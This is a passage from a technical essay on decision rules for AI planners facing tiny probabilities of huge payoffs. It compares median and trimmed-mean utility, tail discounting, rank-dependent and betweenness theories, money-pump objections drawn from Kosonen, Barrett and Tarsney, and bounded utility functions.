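If the agent trims almost half of the probability from each end, only the median is left. *Median utility rather than mean?* (Armstrong, 2015) proposes choosing the policy whose outcome has the highest median. The rule requires only a ranking of outcomes, not a measure of how much better one is than another. It also gives sensible values to gambles with no finite mean, such as the St. Petersburg game, whose median lies between 2 and 4.

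The main argument for the median is that it is often close to the mean when an agent makes many similar choices. The distance between the median and the mean is never more than the average distance of outcomes from the mean, which is never more than the standard deviation, σ. The average result of N similar and independent choices has a standard deviation of σ/√N, so its median is at most that far from its mean. Over 100 million plays of the rare-prize gamble, the median of the average winnings must be within 100 of the mean of 1,000.

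With fewer choices, an agent that maximises the median can behave very differently from one that maximises expected value. Armstrong's example is a driver who finds a seatbelt a trivial nuisance and has a one in a million chance of dying on each journey without it. If the driver will make only 400,000 journeys, never wearing the belt gives the best median, because the driver will probably survive. Armstrong admits that this is ridiculous but replies that life contains many other small risks. By his rough count, a driver who faces five million such risks takes precautions against about 4.5 million of them. The driver still accepts a chance of death just below 50%, although Armstrong argues that counting injuries and other harms would bring the choices closer to those of an expected-value maximiser.

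The same thing happens with the rare-prize gamble. Suppose an agent will choose between the gamble and a sure 1 a million times and must fix the number of gambles in advance. It gets the highest median total by gambling about 693,000 times, just enough for an even chance of winning at least one prize, and taking the sure 1 the other 307,000 times. If it faces only 10,000 such choices, it never gambles. Bostrom's mugger, whose promise has a one in 10 quadrillion chance of coming true, would have to return about seven quadrillion times before the agent would pay.

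Houshalter (2015), in *Against Expected Utility*, argues that maximising expected utility works best over infinitely many bets, but nobody makes infinitely many. He says an agent with a limited number should choose whatever does best in most of its possible futures. Critics replied by defending expected utility from axioms of consistent preference, a defence that doesn't depend on repetition. Houshalter rejects one of those axioms, Independence. Like Armstrong, he wants agents to evaluate whole policies, which Pruss also suggests for clipping.

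Commenters on Armstrong's post objected that the median does not reflect how bad the bad outcomes are. One described a policy that could produce one pony, two ponies, or a universe converted into paperclips. If the three are equally likely, the median outcome is one pony, so the policy ranks equal to a guaranteed pony.

Armstrong (2015), in *Mean of quantiles*, tries a compromise, the average of the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile. More generally, the agent can divide the distribution into n equally probable parts and average the n − 1 values at the boundaries. As n grows, this average approaches the mean, if it exists, but can do so erratically. The rare-prize gamble is worth 0 for every n up to a million. At n = 1,000,001 the highest boundary reaches the prize, and the value jumps to 1,000. It then falls to about 500 at n = 2,000,000 and returns to about 1,000 when a second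 boundary reaches the prize.

A commenter asked Armstrong what such a compromise is supposed to optimise. Theorems about estimation error can't answer this question when the agent already knows the mean, so the choice of n or ε must rest on a judgment about which chances are worth taking. Houshalter accepts this and says there is no universally correct answer.

### Trimming ethical theories

The same methods can combine conflicting ethical theories. An agent that is unsure which theory is right can assign each one a credence, or degree of confidence, and choose the action with the highest credence-weighted average score. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) shows how a theory with very little credence can dominate this average.

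Their example is a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms. It can see one collapsed person in the right-hand room. The left-hand room has four residents, and there is a 50% chance that they are inside. Under a utilitarian theory, the choice depends on expected deaths, while under a deontological theory, saving the visible person is a near-absolute duty. The robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism because most of the people it serves favour it.

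| | Utilitarianism (99%) | Deontology (1%) | Average | 10% trimmed mean or median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 | −1 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 | −2 |

If the robot uses the average, it goes to the right-hand room, against the view in which it has 99% credence. With 10% trimming, it removes the deontological score from both actions and goes left. It also goes left if it uses the median. Trimming here removes only whole theories whose combined credence fits within the limit, whereas tail discounting would also remove part of the utilitarian theory's weight.

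Szabo and colleagues then define degrees of fanaticism. A method is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and actions the agent starts with, someone could add theories with a total credence of at most k that alone determine the ranking of the actions, overriding the other theories. The definition has to cover every starting point because a theory with little credence may reasonably break a tie. If two theories with equal credence exactly oppose each other, a third with 1% credence can determine the ranking without fanaticism. A method is Pascalian if it is k-fanatical for every k, however small.

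They prove that:

- the credence-weighted mean is Pascalian, because a large enough difference in scores can outweigh any credence;
- the mean with a share k trimmed from each end is not fanatical for theories with a total credence of k or less, but is fanatical for any larger share;
- the median is not fanatical for any share below one half.

Choosing the action with the best worst-case score is also Pascalian, so caution alone does not prevent fanaticism. Under the median, a theory with more than half of the credence determines the choice, however high the stakes are according to the other theories. Szabo and colleagues therefore favour moderate trimming.

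Their case for trimming depends partly on comparing theories to voters. They argue that a society would not trust a robot that ignored the views most of its members hold. This gives some support to trimming theories but much less to trimming outcomes, because a 1% chance that a room contains people is not a minority opinion that the majority may overrule.

### Weighting outcomes by rank

Trimming and clipping belong to a family of theories that economists call rank-dependent. In these theories, the weight of an outcome depends on its probability and on its place in the order from worst to best. The economist John Quiggin proposed an early version in 1982, and the philosopher Lara Buchak later defended a related one as an account of rational attitudes to risk. Beckstead and Thomas write the value of a prospect in Buchak's theory as

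Σ [r(P≥x) − r(P>x)] · u(x),

where P≥x is the probability of an outcome at least as good as x, P>x is the probability of a better one, and the risk function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the term in brackets is the probability of x, and the formula gives the ordinary expected utility.

The table gives each rule's risk function when utility equals value, where ε is the share trimmed or clipped at each end. The last two columns show what a chance of winning 10^9 is worth when ε is 1%.

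| Rule | Risk function r(p) | 1% chance | 1.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | p | 10 million | 11 million |
| Tail discounting | 0 up to ε, then (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε), then 1 from 1 − ε | 0 | 1.02 million |
| Pruss's clipping | 0 up to ε, then p, then 1 from 1 − ε | 0 | 11 million |
| Median | 0 below one half, 1 above it | 0 | 0 |

Beckstead and Thomas reproduce the tie-breaker by giving tail discounting's risk function an infinitesimal slope where the table has it flat.

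Those flat stretches prevent fanaticism. A chance p of a prize with utility u is worth r(p) · u, so if r(p) is above zero, a large enough prize outweighs any sure thing. An agent with the very cautious risk function r(p) = p² values the rare-prize gamble at 0.001 and takes the sure 1, but it would accept the same odds for a prize of 10^13, because it values that gamble at 10. Buchak's formal theory requires r to keep rising, so it avoids fanaticism only if utility has an upper limit.

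Beckstead and Thomas say that arguments for Buchak's theory partly carry over to tail discounting, because it is an extreme case of that theory. They still find tail discounting implausible. One reason for discomfort, shown in the table, is that an agent that clips would pay nothing for a 1% chance of the prize but up to 11 million for a 1.1% chance. Trimming removes the sudden jump, but the agent would still pay about a million for an extra tenth of a percentage point.

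### Catoni's equation as a theory of choice

Catoni's estimator weights outcomes by their distance from a central value, not by rank. For a known distribution, the equation becomes

E[ψ((X − y)/T)] = 0,

where E is the expected value over the outcomes X. If X is certain to be c, the solution is y = c. For any other prospect, y is therefore the sure amount that the rule ranks level with it, which economists call a certainty equivalent. In estimation, T grew with the number of rollouts, so the bias disappeared. A planner that already knows the distribution has no sample size to set T by, so the designer must decide how large a deviation has to be before it counts for less.

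This certainty equivalent satisfies a principle called betweenness, which requires any probability mixture of two prospects to rank between them. Suppose prospect F has the value 10 and prospect G the value 4. Because ψ is increasing, the left-hand side of the equation falls as y rises. At y = 10 it is zero for F and negative for G, so it is negative for any mixture of the two. At y = 4 it is positive for any mixture, so the mixture's value lies between 4 and 10.

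Economists have studied theories with this property since the 1980s. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) describes them as generalising expected utility, with indifference curves that are straight lines but need not be parallel. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) states a theorem by Eddie Dekel that preferences satisfy betweenness if and only if the value v of each prospect is the unique solution of an equation of the form

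v = Σ p(x) · u(x, v).

The utility of an outcome x may thus depend on the value v of the prospect it belongs to. Catoni's equation has this form, with u(x, v) = v + ψ((x − v)/T), apart from a rescaling that keeps v between 0 and 1.

Tail discounting violates betweenness. With ε = 1%, a 1.5% chance of 1,000 is worth about 5.10. If a fair coin decides between that gamble and a sure 5.10, the chance of winning 1,000 drops to 0.75%, which the agent trims. The mixture is then worth only about 2.59, although each part is worth about 5.10.

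The rank-dependent and betweenness families overlap very little. Research on financial risk uses a condition closely related to betweenness, that mixing two equally risky distributions leaves the risk unchanged. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) proves that only four kinds of rank-dependent risk measure meet this condition, including quantiles. *Risk Measures with the CxLS property* (Delbaen, Bellini and Bignozzi, 2014) shows that convex risk measures, which never penalise diversification, meet it only if they are generalised shortfall measures. These are defined through an expected loss, much as Catoni's value is defined through an expected ψ.

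The mean and the median belong to both the rank-dependent and the betweenness families. Trimming gives rank-dependent rules that move from the mean towards the median as ε rises from 0 towards one half. Catoni's equation gives betweenness rules that approach the mean when T is very large and the median when T is very small.

Whether Catoni's rule is fanatical depends on how ψ behaves for large deviations, which hardly matters in estimation. If ψ stays at log 2, a small probability p of any prize is worth at most about 0.7pT. For T = 1,000, a one-in-a-million chance is then worth less than 0.001, however large the prize. If ψ instead keeps growing like a logarithm, the rare-prize gamble is worth about 0.027, and the agent still prefers the sure 1. But the agent would take the gamble if the prize were raised to about 10^220, and Yudkowsky's mugger offers far more.

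## Consistency of choices based on trimmed values

An agent that trims can rank two prospects one way when it considers them alone and the other way when they are parts of a larger plan. This is a serious problem for a planner, which builds large plans out of small ones. It can pay for something it could have had for free, or pay to avoid useful information. An agent that maximises expected value has neither problem as long as its prospects have finitely many outcomes, and this contrast is probably the strongest theoretical objection to trimming.

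### The four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent maximises the expected value of some utility function if its preferences satisfy four axioms. For any prospects X, Y and Z, they are:

- Completeness: the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, or Y at least as high as X.
- Transitivity: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
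- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (and otherwise Z).
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

Tail discounting assigns every prospect a number and breaks ties with a second number, so it satisfies Completeness and Transitivity. Kosonen shows that it violates Independence and Continuity.

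Her example against Independence uses three prospects. A pays nothing for sure, B is an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1,000,000, and C pays $1 for sure. The table also includes two mixtures that each give C with 98% probability. The A-mixture otherwise gives A, and the B-mixture otherwise gives B. The agent trims 1% from each end.

| Prospect | Win $1 | Nothing | Lose $1,000,000 | Trimmed value |
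|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 | $0 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 50% | −$499,999.50 |
| C | 100% | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| A-mixture | 98% | 2% | 0 | $0.99 |
| B-mixture | 99% | 0 | 1% | $1.00 |

The agent prefers A to B by half a million dollars, but it prefers the B-mixture to the A-mixture. Mixing B with C reduces the probability of the loss from 50% to 1%, which is just small enough for the agent to trim the loss away, whatever its size. Clipping doesn't prevent this reversal, since Kosonen's stochastic discounting, with a 2% threshold, values the mixtures at $0.98 and $0.99.

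### The money pump

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent, acting on its own preferences, to pay for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses money pumps to defend all four axioms, although Gustafsson finds the case for Continuity weaker than the case for the others. He requires that the agent know all the offers in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more is not necessarily irrational.

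In the pump for Independence, the agent starts with the B-mixture. A chance event with a probability of 2% will decide whether it gets B or C. It faces up to two offers:

1. Before the event, a trader offers to replace the B-mixture with a copy that pays half a cent less in every outcome.
2. If the agent refuses and the event then gives it B, the trader offers to swap B for A at no charge.

The agent reasons backwards from the second offer, where it would take A because A is worth $0 and B is worth −$499,999.50. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave it with the A-mixture, worth just under 99 cents. Accepting gives it a copy of the B-mixture worth 99.5 cents, so it accepts. Whatever happens, it now has half a cent less than if it had refused both offers.

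The fee is small only because the prize is small. If the prize were $1 million and the loss grew in proportion, the agent would pay up to about $10,200. It would also be paying to give up its chance to escape from B. An agent that maximises expected value values the B-mixture at −$9,999.01, so it refuses the first offer and swaps B for A if it can.

Someone might defend the trimming agent by saying that it never had the option of keeping the B-mixture for free, since it knew it would swap B for A later. Kosonen replies that this was true only because of the agent's preferences, and the argument is meant to show that those preferences are irrational.

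The pump works even if the trader is honest. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) gives an example in which the agent pays to avoid information. There is a 10% chance that two boxes are both winners, in which case the risky box contains $1,000,000 or nothing, with equal probability, and the safe box contains $1,000. Otherwise both are losers, and the risky box contains $20 and the safe box $10. With 5% trimmed from each end, the safe box is worth $65 and the risky box $20. (Barrett's version of the rule, which doesn't trim part of an outcome that straddles the edge of a tail, values the safe box at $109.) But once the agent learns whether the boxes are winners, it prefers the risky box either way, by $500,000 to $1,000 or by $20 to $10.

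Suppose the agent can wait for this information and then take either box for free. It knows it would then choose the risky box, which it currently values at only $20, so it will pay up to about $45 to take the safe box now. A planner with these preferences might pay to avoid information, for example by switching off a sensor.

### Resolute choice

An agent that follows resolute choice makes the best plan at the start and carries it out unless something unexpected happens. In the money pump, it plans to refuse both offers, so it keeps the B-mixture and pays nothing. A designer could easily build such a planner by having it compute a policy once and never replan.

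If the event gives the agent B, the agent sticks to its plan and keeps an even chance of losing $1,000,000, which it could give up for free. B could also be much worse. If the event has a probability of 1.01%, B could be a 99% chance of losing $1,000,000, or any larger sum, and a 1% chance of winning $1. The total chance of a loss is still only 1%, so the agent trims it and plans to keep B.

A defender can reply that resolute agents are supposed to do things that would look unreasonable outside a plan. Kosonen thinks this goes too far even for them. She adds that an agent without resolve would have the same problem if it could lock in its later choice in advance, because under tail discounting it should lock in B. But she acknowledges the objection that calling the lock-in irrational may just restate the claim that preferring the B-mixture is irrational, which is the point in dispute. Gustafsson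 also rejects resolute choice, for reasons that don't depend on trimming.

An agent that considers only the current offer escapes this pump but is vulnerable to another. It would refuse the first trade because it expects to keep the B-mixture, though it would later swap B for A if it could. But if it starts with the A-mixture, a trader can charge it a fee to switch to the B-mixture and, if the event gives it B, a further fee to switch back to A.

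### Self-regulation

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed self-regulation as a rule for agents with cyclic preferences. An agent following the rule avoids, where possible, any option that could lead to a result it would reject if it could choose directly among all the available results. Kosonen adapts the rule to problems involving chance by applying it to plans.

In the money pump, the agent would choose the B-mixture from the three available plans. Accepting the first offer leads to a less valuable copy of the B-mixture, and refusing leads to the A-mixture. The agent would have rejected both in a direct choice, so it cannot use self-regulation to decide whether to accept.

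A narrower rule only forbids the agent from paying for a plan it could keep for free. This stops the payment but leaves the agent with the A-mixture, which it ranks below the copy it refused to buy. A trader can also get around the rule by slightly changing the probabilities in the copy. The copy is then no longer exactly what the agent already has, so the rule doesn't apply and the agent pays the fee for an almost identical plan.

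In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) concludes that the money-pump argument for Independence undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities. Much of her discussion also applies to other theories that violate Independence.

### Trimming whole policies

Pruss and Armstrong would have the agent evaluate a whole policy instead of each act. This seems sensible, because small probabilities add up. An agent that takes a one-in-a-million chance a million times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The risk of a one-in-a-million disaster adds up in the same way, but an agent that trims each act will ignore it every time. However, when the agent evaluates whole policies, the value of the rare-prize gamble depends on how many gambles it evaluates together. The table assumes that the agent trims 1% from each end of the total winnings and must either take every gamble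 in the group or take a sure 1 each time.

| Gambles in the group | Chance of at least one prize | Trimmed value per gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0 | Sure 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.995% | 0 | Sure 1 |
| 20,000 | 2% | 500 | Gamble |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 975 | Gamble |

An agent that faces a million such choices always takes the sure 1 if it divides them into a hundred groups of 10,000, but always gambles if it divides them into fifty groups of 20,000. The gambles are the same either way, so the designer has to say which grouping is correct. The group could be everything one planner does in a day, everything it ever does, or everything that all copies of the program do. The planner must also forecast the size of the group. If it expects 20,000 gambles and someone shuts it down after 100, it has followed a policy that it would have rejected had it known the true number.

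Grouping can also make an agent more cautious. In one of Kosonen's examples, an agent can first take a 1% chance of winning $10, losing one cent otherwise. If it wins, it can stake the $10 on a 1% chance of $10,000, and if it wins again, it can stake the $10,000 on a 1% chance of $10,000,000. An agent that trims 0.5% from each end accepts every step, and so takes a one-in-a-million gamble that it would have refused if it had evaluated the whole series at the start.

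Very large groups bring the trimmed value close to the mean, as Armstrong argued for the median. This removes most of the inconsistency but also most of the protection, because an agent that expects enough chances at the prize will take them. Policy-level trimming doesn't stop the money pump either, as Kosonen points out. The best whole policy in that case is to refuse both offers and keep B, so the agent has to be resolute, which has drawbacks.

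### Dominance and tie-breaking

One prospect dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in some. Suppose one plan always yields 2, and a second yields 2 except for a one-in-a-million chance of 10^9. The second plan dominates the first, but both are worth 2 after trimming 1% from each end of their outcome distributions. Tail discounting corrects this with its tie-breaker.

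The tie-breaker creates a problem related to the violation of Continuity. Suppose a plan has an even chance of yielding 1 or nothing, plus a one-in-a-million chance of 10^9. A version whose prize is only 2 has the same trimmed value, so the agent prefers the first plan only because of the tie-breaker. If the first plan also has a one-in-a-trillion chance of yielding nothing, its trimmed value drops very slightly, the tie disappears, and the agent prefers the version with the prize of 2. Kosonen describes a money pump that exploits such preferences. She finds it less worrying than the one for Independence, because the agent at least gets a slightly better chance of something for its money.

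The tie-breaker may not work in a planner that relies on simulation. It needs an estimate of the mean, and if the prize hasn't appeared in the rollouts, the sample means are tied too. If the returns also vary for other reasons, the trimmed estimates will almost never be exactly equal, so the planner rarely uses the tie-breaker and picks one of the two plans more or less at random.

A planner can avoid choosing a dominated plan by simulating both plans with the same random events. Each return from the better plan is then at least as high as the matching return from the worse one, so the better plan's trimmed mean can't be lower. The same holds for the median-of-means if both sets of returns are divided into blocks in the same way.

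The truncated mean can rank a better plan below a worse one, because it counts returns beyond the threshold as 0. With a threshold of 10, a plan that always yields 10 has a truncated mean of 10, and a plan that always yields 11 has a truncated mean of 0. A tie-breaker can't correct this, because the two estimates aren't equal. Variance regularisation has a similar fault, since observing a large reward can lower a plan's estimate by raising its variance.

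### Inconsistencies that come from estimation

The number of rollouts can affect the ranking even when two plans are identical. Suppose a tree search simulates one copy of the rare-prize gamble a million times and another copy 100 million times, trimming six returns from each end. It will almost certainly value the first copy at 0 and the second at about 940. The sample means would also differ by chance, but they wouldn't systematically favor either copy.

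The number of blocks can also change the planner's choice. For the ten returns that include 979, the median-of-means is 100 with two blocks and 2.5 with five, so a planner offered a sure 10 instead would choose the plan when using two blocks and the sure 10 when using five.

The choice can also depend on the random seed, the number that determines which random events a simulation generates. With 100 million rollouts of the rare-prize gamble and 37 blocks, the estimate is 740 in about 47% of runs and 1,110 in nearly all the others. A planner choosing between the gamble and a sure 900 will therefore make opposite choices in about half of all pairs of runs. If it runs a new simulation before each offer, a trader can charge it up to 210 to switch to the gamble after an estimate of 1,110, and up to 160 to switch back after an estimate of 740. A planner using the sample mean would also sometimes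 reverse its choice, since the sample mean has a standard error of 100. Reusing a stored estimate prevents these reversals with either estimator.

Trimming also breaks the rule that the value of a sum equals the sum of the values, and storage can't restore it. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, one of which wins $1,000. An agent that trims 1% from each end values a single ticket at nothing but the full set at $1,000. If it owns the full set and values each ticket separately, it will sell them for a cent each and end up with $10. An agent that values everything it owns together would stop after selling ten. Losing those ten doesn't change the trimmed value, but losing the eleventh would lower it by about a dollar.

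The same happens with losses, as in the 100-step plan where trimming each step removed every accident. The trimmed values of the parts are guaranteed to sum to the trimmed value of the whole if the parts always rise and fall together, but a planner can't assume they will.

### What happens elsewhere

These inconsistencies would count decisively against trimming if the alternative had none. Several philosophers think fanaticism is the more consistent view. Wilkinson argues, for example, that people who reject it must let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt.

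Barrett gives an example similar to Kosonen's agent who might go to heaven anyway. An agent who uses tail discounting favours a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives over research that has a 10^−18 chance of creating 10^27 happy lives. But if there is also a 1% chance that 10^27 happy lives will exist whatever the agent does, and the threshold is below 1%, that outcome is no longer in the tail. The agent then favours the research, which adds a billion lives in expectation.

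Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that most real choices make a small change to a probability that is already substantial, as voting and working to prevent human extinction usually do. On this view, tail discounting is just as fanatical as expected value in such choices. For example, a planner that already has a 50% chance of a prize of 10^9, and trims 1% from each end, will value an extra one-in-a-million chance of that prize at about 1,020.

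The principle that tail discounting violates here is separability, which says that adding the same background to two prospects should not change how they compare. A further argument combines it with stochastic dominance. A prospect stochastically dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Barrett illustrates the argument with five equally likely states:

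| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure thing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Background | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Long shot plus background | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sure thing plus background | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With the background included, both options give a one-in-five chance of each of the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. For the remaining one-in-five chance, the long shot yields 1,000 and the sure thing yields 5, so the long shot stochastically dominates. By separability, the long shot is also better without the background. With a million states instead of five, the same construction shows that the rare-prize gamble is better than a sure 1. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and separability, and thinks value has no upper limit, must therefore accept fanaticism.

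Barrett's reply relies on Russell's result that stochastic dominance and separability contradict each other if value is unlimited. Suppose a pointer lands left or right with equal probability. One prospect yields 2 if it lands left and a St. Petersburg prize of 4, 8, 16 and so on if it lands right. Its mirror image yields the St. Petersburg prize on the left and 2 on the right. The two have the same odds of every prize, so they are equally good by stochastic dominance. Adding the first prospect to itself yields 4, 8, 16 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Adding it to the mirror image yields 6, 10, 18 and so on with the same probabilities, which is better. Adding the same background has made two equally good prospects unequal, which violates separability. Fanatics therefore can't keep both principles either.

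The contradiction needs infinitely many outcomes, so a fanatic could accept separability only for finite cases. Barrett objects that we should accept separability because we should ignore what we can't affect, and that this reason applies equally to infinite cases. He adds that in practice we can't be certain the background is finite. This is a strong reply to someone choosing a theory of rational choice for the whole universe, but it has less force for a planner whose model contains only finitely many outcomes, because there the mean satisfies both principles and tail discounting still violates separability.

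Barrett leans towards trimming changes to a baseline, as Kosonen suggested for the mugger. This gives the intuitive answer about the charity whatever the background is, but it sometimes violates stochastic dominance and allows a new money pump. Suppose an agent trims 5% from each end and has a sure $1,000,000. A trader offers a 95% chance of $1,000,000 plus a sure $50. The agent would gain $50 but take a 5% risk of losing nearly $1,000,000. It trims that risk, so it pays a fee to switch. It then pays again to switch to a 90% chance plus a sure $100. Returning to the sure $1,000,000 would now raise its chance of getting the money by 10 percentage points, which is too much to trim completely, so the agent will pay up to about $55,000 to return.

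### Unbounded value has its own money pump

*Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a series of trades that shows where fanaticism leads. Each trade makes a happy life ten times longer but cuts the chance of getting it by 0.1%, and anyone who doesn't get it dies immediately. Each trade looks attractive, and refusing one seems timid. But after some 50,000 trades, the chance of survival is less than one in 10^21.

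This outcome is unappealing but not inconsistent. Russell and Isaacs, whose argument Barrett sets out, found a case that is inconsistent. Suppose an agent's utility is proportional to money without limit, and it owns a ticket to a St. Petersburg game that pays $2, $4, $8 and so on. A trader offers a ticket to a separate game, played with a different coin, that pays $3, $5, $9 and so on with the same probabilities. The new ticket is slightly better, so the agent pays a small fee to switch. The trader then plays the game on the new ticket and reveals the prize. The prize is always finite, and the agent values its old ticket above any finite amount, so it will pay any finite sum to switch back to the ticket it started with.

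An agent that trims 1% from each end avoids this pump, because it values the original game at about $6.80. It will switch back if the new ticket wins $3 or $5, but will keep a prize of $9 or more.

Kosonen explains that agents with unbounded utility are vulnerable here because they violate a version of Independence that covers infinitely many possibilities. Barrett concludes that fanatics are no more consistent over time than people who trim, and perhaps less so, because there is no limit on what they can lose. That seems fair for the theories in general, but a planner's designer can prevent the failure of unbounded utility more easily than the failure of trimming. Gustafsson's defence of expected utility covers prospects with finitely many outcomes, and a designer can restrict a planner's model to those. Kosonen's money pump against trimming needs only three outcomes, so the same restriction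 doesn't stop it.

### Between fanaticism and its rejection

To fully satisfy the intuition against fanaticism, including when the prize is already likely, a rule must always prefer a sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability, whatever the stakes. Tarsney proves that any such rule leads to cyclic preferences if every outcome can be improved and the agent prefers a sure better outcome to a sure worse one. The table shows how this happens with three equally likely states.

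| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| P1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| P2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| P3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step down the table raises the value by 1 in two of the states and lowers it by 3 in the third. An agent that ignores changes affecting only a third of the probability would accept every step and end up with a sure 3 instead of a sure 4. With a million states, the same thing happens to an agent that ignores one-in-a-million changes, but it takes a million steps. Tarsney admits that such long cycles would make the agent hard to exploit. Tail discounting avoids cycles only because it doesn't fully satisfy the intuition.

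He recommends allowing incomplete preferences, so that an agent can have no preference between a sure gain and a long shot. Its choices then supply the missing preferences. Once it has traded P0 for P1 and P1 for P2, it treats P2 as at least as good as P0. Because P0 is better than P3, the agent will refuse to trade P2 for P3. Such an agent can turn down long shots for a long time without accepting a sure loss, but it must remember its earlier choices.

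Elsewhere, Tarsney proposed a theory that requires agents only to avoid stochastically dominated options. In a simple choice between a sure 1 and the rare-prize gamble, neither dominates, so the agent may take either. If the agent is uncertain enough about how much value the world contains independently of its choice, many gambles with a higher expected value become dominant, as the long shot did in Barrett's table, and the agent must take them. But it may still refuse gambles whose advantage comes from extreme payoffs with small enough probabilities. The theory thus requires ordinary risk-taking without requiring fanaticism. A planner still has to choose when neither option dominates, so its designer would need to add a rule for those cases.

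## Comparison with bounded utility

A designer who doesn't want a planner to chase tiny chances of huge gains can bound its utility function instead of changing how it averages over outcomes. No outcome can then count for more than a fixed amount, and the planner maximises expected utility in the ordinary way. This avoids most of the inconsistencies of trimming, but the designer has to decide where to set the bound.

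### Two bounded utility functions

A hard cap B leaves ordinary outcomes alone and treats anything beyond the cap as equal to it:

u(x) = max(−B, min(x, B)).

A smooth bound makes each extra unit count for a little less than the one before:

u(x) = B(1 − e^(−x/B)).

For small x this is almost the same as x, and for large x it approaches B. An agent with a hard cap is indifferent between any two amounts above B, so it may pick a plan that another plan dominates, whereas an agent with the smooth function always prefers more. However, the smooth function has no lower limit. For example, a loss of 5B has a utility of about −147B.

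If utility always lies between a minimum m and a maximum M, an event of probability p can shift a plan's expected utility by at most p(M − m). A mugger whose promise has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of coming true can therefore raise the expected utility of paying him by at most a quadrillionth of that range, even if he names a number as large as Yudkowsky's.

The table applies a hard cap to the rare-prize gamble.

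| Cap | Expected utility of the gamble | Choice against a sure 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 0.1 | Sure 1 |
| 10^6 | 1 | Indifferent |
| 10^7 | 10 | Gamble |
| 10^9 or more | 1,000 | Gamble |

The smooth function has almost the same break-even point. Once the prize is well above the cap, making it larger changes nothing.

An agent that starts with nothing and can have a sure v below the cap B will refuse any gamble whose chance of winning is less than v/B. With a cap of 10^6, it gives up a sure 1 only for a chance of at least one in a million, and it won't give up a sure 100,000 for a 9% chance of any prize, however large. Under tail discounting, the threshold probability is the same whatever the agent would have to give up.

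### Fixed and moving thresholds

Bounded utility and robust estimation can involve the same arithmetic. A planner that clips every return at a fixed cap and averages the results is computing the sample mean of u(X), where u is the hard-capped utility function. As the number of rollouts grows, this average converges to the plan's expected utility. A Winsorised mean with fixed cut-offs is therefore an estimate of expected utility under a bounded utility function.

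The estimators with good guarantees raise their thresholds as the number of samples grows. For the rare-prize gamble at δ = 0.01, Bubeck and colleagues' truncation threshold is about 5 × 10^7 after 10,000 rollouts, which excludes the prize. After 100 million rollouts it is about 5 × 10^9, which includes it. If we read the threshold as a limit on the size of prize the planner values, that limit rises with the computing power available for rollouts.

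These thresholds are also too high to make an agent very cautious. An agent that clipped the prize at 5 × 10^7, instead of replacing it with zero, would value the gamble at about 50 and take it. The formula gives a threshold below 10^6 only for four rollouts or fewer.

Cut-offs that depend on the distribution also differ from a utility function because they can make the same outcome count differently in different plans. If the planner clips 1% from each end, a return of 100 counts in full in a plan that yields it 2% of the time and otherwise yields 0, but it counts as 0 if the plan yields it only 0.5% of the time. A utility function must give the outcome the same utility in both plans, which is why bounded utility satisfies Independence and why the money pump against trimming doesn't work on it.

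### Sampling cost

Bounded returns can't be heavy-tailed, so the plain sample mean has a good guarantee. If utilities have a range of R, Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error after n rollouts is at most

R √(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

At δ = 0.01 this is 1.6R/√n. The planner doesn't need to know the variance, and it needs no blocks or trimming.

The number of rollouts required by Hoeffding's inequality grows with the square of the range. For an error below 0.5 at δ = 0.01, it requires about 106,000 rollouts with a cap of 100 and about 10 trillion with a cap of 10^6. This is more than necessary here because the inequality ignores how rare the prize is. Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance, requires about 49 million rollouts for the rare-prize gamble with a cap of 10^6.

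A low cap also solves a problem that no estimator could. After 10,000 samples that are all zero, the chance of an unseen prize could still be as high as 0.046%, at 99% confidence. With a cap of 2,000, that chance adds at most 0.92 to the gamble's expected utility, so the planner can take the sure 1 with some confidence. With a cap of 10^6, it could add 460, so the planner still can't tell which option is better.

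### Existing wealth and other prospects

Capping the utility of total reward makes an agent's choices depend on how much reward it already has. Suppose utility equals total reward up to a cap of 10, and the agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a 50% chance of 3. If it starts with nothing, it prefers the gamble, which has an expected utility of 1.5. If it already has 9, it prefers the sure reward, which brings its utility to 10, while the gamble gives an expected utility of 9.5. A planner searching a tree of futures must therefore track the total reward along each path and apply the utility function to the final sum.

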